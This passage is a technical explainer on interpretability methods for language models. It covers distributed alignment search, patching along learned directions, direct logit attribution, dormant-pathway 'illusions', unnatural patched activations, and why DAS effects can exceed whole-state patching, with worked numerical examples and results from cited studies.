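Whichever method produced the direction, the researcher can test it by patching. Let h be the activation in the run she wants to change and h′ the activation in the run that supplies the new value. Patching along u replaces only the projection:

h_patched = h + (u·h′ − u·h)u.

With u = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, 1) and h′ = (−1, 2), the projections of h and h′ on u are 2.6 and 1.0. The patched activation is (3, 1) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28). The patch changes the projection on u to 1.0 and leaves the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged.

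DAS uses this operation to find the direction in the first place:

1. Choose a layer and token position, and start from a random direction u.
2. For each pair of prompts, run the model on one prompt x, patching along u with the activation from the other.
3. Measure how much probability the model gives to y′, the answer that belongs to the other prompt.
4. Adjust u by gradient descent to raise this probability, leaving the model's own weights fixed, and repeat.

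The training objective is to minimise

L(u) = −Σ log P(y′ | x, with h replaced by h_patched),

where the sum runs over the training pairs. Tigges and colleagues instead maximised the logit difference in favour of the wanted answer. To train a subspace of k dimensions, one replaces u with k orthogonal directions and swaps all their projections at once. The researcher has to choose k, for example by comparing several values, as *Beyond the Readout* (2026) does with 16, 22 and 32 dimensions. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions during training.

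Tigges and colleagues tested each direction in Pythia-1.4B on movie prompts with new adjectives and on 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. A change of 100% means the patched run reached the same logit difference as the prompt that supplied the projection.

| Direction | Movie prompts: change in logit difference | Real reviews: change in logit difference | Real reviews: verdicts flipped |
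|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

These are the best results across layers. All the methods found a direction that affects the output, including principal components, which had no access to the labels. DAS had the largest effect but overshot on the movie prompts. Giving it more dimensions hardly changed its score on those prompts, but on real reviews the share of flipped verdicts fell to 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. The extra dimensions apparently fitted peculiarities of the training prompts.

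DAS trains on the model's output, so a large effect is partly a result of that training. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) checked for this on 29 linguistic tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" after "The author near the senators". It measured how far patching along each direction shifted the log-odds towards the other prompt's answer, then corrected for how well the same method could make the model produce arbitrary answers. In Pythia-1B, DAS shifted the log-odds by 10.7, compared with 3.7 for a probe and 3.2 for the difference of means. After the correction, the probe scored 4.2, DAS 3.3 and the difference of means 3.1. The probe's corrected score was higher than that of DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

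A successful DAS direction may encode something simpler than the concept it was trained for. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, found a representation that perfectly matched the entailment relation between two words, but this representation could be decomposed into representations of which words they were.

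### Crediting components by projection

Once the direction is fixed, working out each component's share takes one dot product per component. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and three components write to the stream:

| Component | Writes | Projection on u |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| C | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| Sum | (1.5, 2.5) | 2.9 |

B and C write vectors of the same length, but C adds 1.1 to the projection onto the concept direction, while B slightly reduces it. The total of 2.9 describes only one prompt, so explaining why two prompts lead to different answers requires comparing each component's projections on both. If A contributes 1.9 on the other prompt, it accounts for only 0.1 of the difference, even though it contributes the most on both.

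A component's projection also depends on how active it is. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely their directions aligned with a truth probe, and deleting the top 16 flipped 6.1% of the model's answers. Deleting 16 features chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's score (alignment multiplied by activation) flipped 17.6%. However, even an exact contribution to the probe's score does not measure a feature's effect on the model's behaviour. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe moved the probe's score nearly five times as far as deleting features that mattered to both probe and model, yet flipped fewer answers.

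The researcher therefore has to patch the components she has credited, first along the direction alone and then along all directions. Tigges and colleagues did this for a circuit of nine heads that completes the movie prompts in GPT-2 small. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone lowered the logit difference by 54.8% and flipped 58.3% of the predictions, compared with 75% and 97% for patching along all directions. Most of these heads' contribution passes through the sentiment direction, but a substantial part doesn't.

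At some positions, a single direction accounts for nearly all of the activation's effect on accuracy. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on real reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Deleting the sentiment direction only at the commas reduced accuracy from 100% to 82%, and replacing the entire activation at every comma with an average reduced it to 81%. Deleting the direction at all tokens reduced accuracy to 62%, so almost half of the direction's effect came from commas, which have no sentiment of their own. The model evidently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it.

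The same method can trace what drives a single neuron, with the neuron's input weights as the direction. One neuron in layer 3 of GPT-2 small responds to "hesitate" after a negation, and its output lies along the sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and traced the difference in the neuron's input mainly to three attention heads and one MLP layer. Only a few neurons in that MLP layer contributed much, including one that responds to words like "not" and "don't".

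### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is a special case of this method that splits the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" into one term per component. Its direction, w_Mary − w_John, comes from the unembedding, so we don't have to train it or check whether the model uses it. One run of the model is enough. The results can still mislead in three ways.

The contributions add up to the score only if the researcher treats the final normalisation's scaling factor as fixed. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the normalisation divides it by its length of 5, and the output direction is (1, 0). The score is 3/5 = 0.6. A component that wrote (0, 4) is assigned a contribution of 0, because its output is at right angles to the output direction. But without this component, the stream would be (3, 0), with a length of 3 and a score of 1.0, so the component lowers the score by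 0.4 by making the stream longer. Rushing and Nanda found that the same effect accounts for part of the self-repair that follows the removal of a head.

Later layers may also erase what a component wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tracked the output b of head 0.2 through a small four-layer model. They measured how much of b remained in the residual stream a with the ratio a·b / ‖b‖², which is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if it is gone. The ratio stayed close to 1 until layer 2, where six heads wrote roughly the opposite of b and reduced the ratio to 0.12. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading b, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to b and not cancelling it by coincidence.

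Direct logit attribution counts the original output and its erasure as separate contributions. For every unit of logit difference attributed to head 0.2, about −0.6 was attributed to the six erasing heads on average. Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts for which head 0.2's attribution was clearly spurious. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head appeared to raise the logit of "bottom" relative to "top", but the effect was just as strong when the head's input came from unrelated text, whereas other heads with high attributions lost much of them under the same test. The evidence comes from one head in one small model, but the test is easy to repeat on other heads and models. Janiak and colleagues also recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside direct logit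 attribution.

Direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects. For example, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, so the method attributes their effect to the name movers. A head with a low direct contribution may therefore still belong in the circuit.

### When a model encodes a property but doesn't use it

Attribution by projection goes wrong most seriously when the model hardly uses the concept. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied four language models that accept speech. They played each model recordings in which the same words formed a question or a statement depending on intonation, and asked which it was. They scored the answers on a scale where 0% is the performance of a model given only a transcript and 100% is that of a model also given a written note about the intonation.

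Three of the models scored between 30% and 36%, although their late layers distinguished questions from statements fairly well. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, scored 0% and answered "statement" for every recording, even though a linear probe on one of its late layers separated the two classes perfectly. Attribution would give full credit to the components that write this distinction to the residual stream, although the distinction has no visible effect on the model's answer.

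Peng and Nuchged then added the difference of means to the activation at the answer position. This shifted the answer in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and task they tested, including tasks on emotions. In 15 of them, a large enough addition brought the detection rate for the target class to its ceiling, but it also made the model classify some recordings of the opposite class as the target class. Later layers can evidently respond to the direction if the activation's projection onto it is large enough. They may not do so in an ordinary run, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the unedited model relies on the concept.

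The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't use a concept because deleting the concept's direction does no harm. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, deleted the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. The deletion hadn't removed the concept, so it couldn't show whether the model needed the concept. In a pretrained Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), deleting one direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but deleting more directions until no linear probe worked eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy on the task. When a deletion has no effect, retraining a probe is a quick way to check whether the concept can still be read from what is left.

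### Whether a direction works on new data

The sentiment directions lost much of their effect when applied to real reviews instead of the movie prompts. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, give two reasons this can happen. The direction may include something that just happened to appear with the concept in the training data, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts.

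To test for the first problem, they looked for directions that separate singular from plural subjects. In their training data, 95% of the singular subjects were simple ("The grandfather"), while 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause ("The grandfathers that the father visits"). They tested the directions on data with the same correlation, no correlation, and the reverse correlation. The table gives the accuracy for layer 10 of GPT-2.

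| Direction | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |

A rule based only on whether a sentence has a relative clause would score 95%, 50% and 5%, so the difference of means was measuring almost nothing but sentence structure. Intervening along it still made the wrong verb form more likely than the right one, on average, in the uncorrelated and reversed data, probably because it contains the vector for number as well as the one for sentence structure, like the mixture of "cat" and "happy" above. A direction can therefore change a concept but be useless for measuring it, which makes it unsuitable for crediting components by their projections.

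Karlekar and colleagues' method, CARE, trains one direction shared by all contexts, plus a separate direction for each context at right angles to the shared one. Its shared direction for harmful requests in Gemma-2B correctly classified 79.7% of the prompts in an unseen dataset, compared with about 65% for the difference of means and the probe. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the shared direction's accuracy fell to between 44% and 52%, about chance, when the correlation was reversed. The method also requires someone to identify and label the relevant contexts beforehand.

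In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the encoding of sentiment is shared across contexts. They described 221 events positively and negatively, in four tones and for four audiences, and subtracted the activation for each negative text from the activation for its positive counterpart. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference for unseen events pointed in almost the same direction as one computed from the training events (cosine similarity 0.95 to 0.98). For a single pair of texts, however, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

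Some of the remainder reflects differences in wording between the two texts, which averaging cancels out. But Du and colleagues could also predict the tone and audience from the remainder better than chance on unseen events. Adding the tone-related part to Llama's activations changed the tone of its output as intended in 92.8% of blind comparisons, while the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of the outputs. The sentiment direction therefore carries over well across tones, but a researcher who tracks only this direction will miss heads that adjust how the sentiment is expressed.

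## Checking a direction for dormant pathways and unnatural states

Patching along a direction can change a model's answer as intended even if the model never uses that direction. DAS is especially prone to this problem because it can select any direction that produces the intended output. The patch may work only because it puts the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, in which case we learn little about the model's normal computation.

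### How a patch can open a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. Its input is a single number x. The input weights (1, 0, 1) turn x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output weights (0, 2, 1) turn that into 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The network therefore copies its input through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is causally disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but changing it would affect the output.

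Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 1 and patches in the projection onto v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) from a run on input 5. This direction combines the first two units and leaves out the third.

1. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their projections on v differ by 4/√2, and the whole difference comes from the disconnected unit.
2. The patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), so the activation becomes (3, 2, 1).
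3. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

Patching the third unit alone would also give 5, so we can't tell from the output which direction the network uses. But after the patch along v, the third unit still holds the old value of 1, and the change reaches the output through the dormant unit. Patching either of the first two units alone would have no effect.

More generally, v can mix a disconnected and a dormant direction with weights cos α and sin α. The patch then moves the activation along the dormant direction by cos α · sin α times the difference between the two activations along the disconnected one. This shift is largest when α is 45 degrees, so searching for the strongest effect tends to select an equal mixture.

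Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs of directions in many MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so its output matrix has a null space (the directions it maps to zero) of at least 2,304 dimensions. The neurons receive the signals that pass through the stream, so activations along some null-space directions will vary with a signal that the layer doesn't use. The output matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one from which later heads read the signal. An MLP layer between two communicating components can therefore contain both directions of such a pair without taking part in the behaviour.

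### A learned direction in GPT-2

The indirect object circuit is a test case. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which relay the position of the repeated name, and the name movers. But Wang and colleagues found that this MLP did not contribute significantly.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, using names and templates that didn't occur in training. They then split each direction into a disconnected part and an output-connected part. For the MLP, the disconnected part lies in the null space of the output matrix. The residual stream has no such null space, because later heads together read all of its dimensions, so they split that direction using the 192 dimensions that the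 queries of the three name movers can read.

In the table, 100% means that the patch removed the whole logit difference, and a negative score means that it increased it.

| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its output-connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
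| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its output-connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

As in the three-unit network, the MLP direction has its effect only when both of its parts are present. Patching the whole layer gives every neuron its actual value from the other prompt, and this slightly strengthens the right answer. Patching along the learned direction works only because it changes some of this activity and leaves the rest unchanged.

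The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, and Makelov and colleagues give further evidence that the model uses this direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the heads and MLP layers, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders. Any signal from an earlier component must also pass through the residual stream at that token position, so it cannot bypass the patch.

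In another test, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This change reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. A random layer can't have learned anything about names, so whether such a direction exists depends more on where a layer is than on what it has learned. Using 100 dimensions instead of one didn't solve the problem either. The effect was 62% but fell to 17% when the connected and disconnected parts were patched as separate dimensions. Directions trained to change facts in GPT-2 XL behaved similarly, which may help explain why editing a fact can work in a layer that doesn't store it.

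### Illusion or discovery?

Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the term and argues that the null-space test can also fail directions that the network uses. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1). Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), lies in the null space. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit loses 80% of its effect.

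This calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. For the third unit, the rescaled part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the third unit look even worse, but here it makes the unit look better. Rescaling also gives the full effect for the direction that opens the dormant pathway, because this network has only one output and all connected parts lie along the same line. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit, so neither version of the test singles out the suspect direction here.

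The GPT-2 result is less vulnerable to this objection. In the small network, the true pathway runs through the same layer as the dormant one, so the connected part of the suspect direction overlaps with it. In GPT-2, the true signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, and the connected part had little effect even after rescaling. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that a large null-space part isn't a fault in itself. Natural activations vary only in some directions, and these need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next weights.

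Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that if a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's choice stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend using the logit difference because several heads carry the position signal, so changing one component will rarely flip the answer. The criticism is stronger for the factual experiments, which trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may simply make the model output the other prompt's answer.

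Another disagreement is over the choice of basis. We can instead describe the first two hidden units by the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The first direction then contributes x to the output, the second −x, and the third unit x, so the network computes x − x + x. Described this way, the patch changes one of two active copies of the input instead of activating a dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network. In GPT-2, however, a change of basis that gave the MLP direction the role of the true one would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. They consider this a poor description because attention heads and MLPs seem to perform different functions. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

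The two sides largely agree on the measurements but disagree about whether an effect through a normally inactive pathway is an error or a discovery about the network's causal structure. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the intended answer 70% of the time, and the one in the MLP neurons did so 4% of the time. Whether the effect counts as an error depends on the claim being made. The MLP result is good evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this direction to pass on the order of the names, but not against the claim that changing the direction can influence the output. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect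 seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### Why patches produce unnatural activations

No input to the three-unit network produces the patched activation (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching only part of an activation often creates states like this. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc.

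Swapping coordinates between some pair of activations will produce a state outside the natural set unless that set contains every combination of its coordinate values. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes meet this condition. The same applies to DAS, which swaps coordinates after a rotation. A given patch may still stay inside the natural set, but some patches will leave it if a researcher tries enough pairs.

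Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move activations from natural ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added a difference of means to activations and, separately, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, they used Boundless DAS. They compared natural and altered activations by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings.

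A departure from natural activations is harmless for many purposes if later layers don't respond to it. For example, if a later layer responds only to the sign of a number, a patch can combine that number with values that never accompany it in natural runs, and the output will stay the same as long as the sign does.

Grant and colleagues construct a network to show how a harmful departure arises. Four numbers feed three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. The network's prediction is class A if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit's input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive for these four activations.

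The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so the third unit's input becomes 0.5 while the other two units stay inactive. The answer changes to A, but through a unit that no natural activation turns on. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also changes the answer, but through the first unit, which is active for one of the natural class A activations. The same edit can therefore succeed through a normal pathway on one input and a dormant one on another.

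As a check, Grant and colleagues project the altered activation onto the region between the natural class A activations. The answer then no longer changes, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural activations caused the effect. But in this example, both altered activations project to the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't assign to class A. The projection therefore also eliminates the change in the answer that came through a normal unit.

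An abnormal state may also produce abnormal outputs only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the altered activation usually leads to class A, but with certain context values it leads to a third class, even though no natural activation would lead to that class with those values. Testing a patch in one context can't rule this out.

### Training directions to stay close to natural activations

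One way to reduce the risk is to penalise unnatural activations while training the direction. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss, which needs a target for each patch. If a patch should produce the combination "singular subject, past tense", for instance, the target t is the average natural activation for inputs that already have this combination. The loss is

L_CL = ½‖h_patched − t‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, t),

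and the researcher adds ε times this loss to the usual DAS objective. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

In a small synthetic classifier, Grant and colleagues replaced the DAS objective with a version of the loss that applied only along the learned directions. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that weren't used in training. The method needs suitable natural activations, which were scarce in the language model's dataset, so Grant and colleagues generated more prompts. It also penalises harmless departures along with harmful ones, and a dormant pathway can remain even when the distance is smaller.

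### Running the checks

For a direction in an MLP's neurons, a researcher can split it into a part in the null space of the output weights and a connected part orthogonal to that space, then rescale the connected part to length one and patch along it. If most of the effect disappears, as it did in GPT-2, the original patch probably relied on a dormant pathway, though the third unit in the small network shows that this test can be misleading. For a direction in the residual stream, she has to choose which later components to count as reading from it and compare the result with chance. A random direction would have about half its length in the 192 dimensions that the name movers read, while the learned direction had 91% of its length there.

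She can then **compare projections on natural inputs**. In GPT-2, the null-space part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did. The MLP's output also varied only weakly along the direction that the name movers read, until the patch made it vary strongly. This comparison tests for dormancy because a dormant direction is one that doesn't vary on natural inputs. As Wu and colleagues object, separation in activations is only a correlation, but the patch provides the causal evidence. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) uses such a check to support a causal claim about a subspace. The subspace was the least dormant of those examined, and deleting it destroyed the model's factual recall, while deleting a matched random subspace had no effect.

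The third check is to **measure the distance from natural activations**. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. It flags activations with D above 2 and treats the departure as harmful if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. Both thresholds need care. For roughly Gaussian activations with 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation already has a D of about 28, so it is better to set the cutoff from natural examples. A large effect also doesn't distinguish a dormant pathway from a normal one.

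A short distance doesn't prove that a patch is safe either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along one direction never moves an activation further than replacing it completely. In the three-unit network, the patch that opened the dormant pathway moved the activation by 2.8, half the distance between the two natural activations.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance checks by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the natural prompts in the experiment, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", successes through a planted pathway were farther from nearby natural activations than genuine successes were in 21% to 46% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden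 pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change decide the answer, while genuine successes often need larger changes.

Their alternative test reruns the patched model while keeping each MLP neuron in later layers within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, this test ranked the false success higher 82% to 100% of the time. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the figure fell to 39% to 70% in the three larger models.

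DAS readily used these pathways. In the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. For GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen added a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers. This cut the share of successes that relied mainly on such pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and reduced the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%.

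In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the usual kinds, including DAS, depended strongly on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where about 30% of DAS's successes depended strongly on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred it from the direction it had first found and from the top one or four principal components. The test would have missed nearly all pathways that depend only on unusual combinations of neuron activations. The experiments patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions, so the low rates may not apply to directions found in MLP neurons.

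## Comparing a learned direction with patching the whole state

Patching a trained direction often changes a model's output more than patching the full activation that contains it. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues trained with DAS produced 109.8% of the full change in logit difference in Pythia-1.4B. Their code patched the direction at every token position of a layer. Replacing the whole residual stream at those positions produces exactly 100% of the change, so one direction seems to contribute more than the whole stream.

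In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that such an excess comes largely from the DAS training objective rather than from the network, so a larger effect isn't in itself better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

### Whole-state patching as the reference

Whole-state patching replaces the full activation at a site without fitting any parameters, so its effect, G, shows how much the network itself passes on through that site. Effects are measured in units of the total effect T, the change in the logit difference when the whole prompt is replaced.

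G exactly equals T if the site covers every token position in one layer and the two prompts have the same length. They are also equal if the site is the final residual stream at the last position, which the model turns into its prediction. In both cases, all later computation depends on the prompt only through the patched activations, so the patched run must produce the other prompt's output.

At a smaller site, such as one word in a middle layer, the reference for a learned direction is G rather than T, and the researcher has to measure G. It is usually below T but can be higher. In Pythia-410M, replacing the full activations at the adjective and the verb of the movie prompts produced 120.3% of T at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Evidently, a run that mixes activations from two prompts can produce a more extreme output than either prompt does alone.

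### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the difference between the two activations at a site, and w the gradient of the logit difference there. To first order, as in attribution patching, the effect of whole-state patching is

G ≈ w·Δ.

Patching along a direction d changes the activation by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ).

If we split the activation space into orthogonal directions, the changes along them add up to Δ, and their effects add up to G. The effect of one direction therefore exceeds G exactly when the combined effect of the others is negative.

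Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The prompts differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds to both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1.

| Patched direction d | w·d | d·Δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the direction of the change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.707, 0.707), the direction of the gradient | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1 |
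| (0.924, 0.383), halfway between those two | 1.307 | 0.924 | 1.207 |
| (−0.383, 0.924), at right angles to the halfway direction | 0.541 | −0.383 | −0.207 |

Patching along the halfway direction changes the activation by (0.854, 0.354). The second coordinate is the same for both prompts, so whole-state patching doesn't change it, but the halfway patch raises it, which affects the output. The direction with the largest effect is therefore not the one along which the concept varies. A gradient of (0, 1) would give the dormant-pathway case, in which whole-state patching has no effect but patching along the best direction has an effect of 0.5.

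How much a single direction's effect can exceed G depends on the angle θ between the gradient and the change. For angles below 90 degrees, the largest effect of any single direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times G, which is 1.207G at 45 degrees and 3.38G at 80 degrees.

A single direction usually has to work for many prompt pairs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The sum of M's diagonal entries is the average effect of whole-state patching, and M's largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect a single direction can have. Neither depends on which direction is trained. In the example above, M has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207.

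The training objective determines where in this range the direction falls. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the model is certain of the other prompt's answer. Whole-state patching rarely produces that certainty, so training can still lower the loss by pushing the effect beyond G. The logit difference that Tigges and colleagues maximised has no upper limit. A difference of means is computed without using the output, so it has no bias towards the halfway direction. If every pair differs along the same line, the difference of means lies along that line and has the same effect as whole-state patching.

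### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz used 90 tasks from six published sources, including CausalGym, film reviews and indirect object identification. They trained single directions with DAS in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each case, they started from the same three random directions and changed only the training objective. They then removed combinations of model and task with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168.

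The first experiment patched the final residual stream at the last position, where G equals T. When the direction was trained with cross-entropy, its effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. When it was trained with a squared error that penalises any departure from T, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

They also tested CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. CDAS makes the same patch as DAS but trains it to match the model's whole next-token distribution on the other prompt, instead of rewarding one answer. Its median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T in each model, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95.

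The angle formula was also accurate. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, and the formula predicted the largest achievable effect to within a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which caps its final logits and so fits the first-order approximation less well.

A more benign explanation for an excess is that the two prompts differ in two features with opposite effects, in which case a direction that isolates one of them should have a larger effect than patching the whole state. This could happen in CausalGym's agreement tasks, which change the noun along with its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs that change only the number. The excess was about as large as before and appeared in all 84 cases, while changing only the noun had no effect on average. These pairs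 can't rule out an opposing effect from some other feature of plural forms.

Testing on new prompts didn't remove the excess either. On indirect object sentences with unseen templates, the direction exceeded T in all 13 cases with two names. A held-out test reveals effects specific to the training prompts, but the halfway direction pushes the output too far on every prompt. When the test sentences were constructed differently from the training sentences, the excess often disappeared, mostly because no single direction could exceed T on them any more.

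Indirect object sentences with twenty names are an exception. They need many different answers, and no single direction reached T in any model. With 16 dimensions, DAS exceeded T in every case, so a one-dimensional test can also miss cases where DAS exceeds T.

The excess was larger in larger models. The largest achievable effect grew by a median of 24% to 41% per task from the smallest to the largest of three sizes of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama, while the effect of the DAS direction grew by 16% to 29%.

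### Sites inside the network

Researchers mostly use DAS in earlier layers, to find where a model represents a concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 earlier-layer sites (a site is one part of the sentence at one layer) in the six smallest models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T.

Patching a site alone would underestimate its effect if the site matters only in combination with another, as in an AND circuit. The researchers therefore also measured G\*, the effect of a site in its best context. G\* is the larger of the site's effect alone and the effect it adds when they also patch one other part of the sentence in the same layer. DAS still exceeded G\* at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, G\* wasn't significantly above zero but DAS had a clear, usually small effect (median 0.04 T). A map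 of DAS effects would suggest that the network uses these sites, although whole-state patching gives no evidence that it does.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A head's attention to a site depends on the dot product of the site's activation with some vector a. If a is at right angles to Δ, whole-state patching doesn't change this attention, to first order. But patching along a direction halfway between a and Δ raises the attention score by half the product of their lengths, which can be enough to make the head attend to a site that normally gets little attention. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

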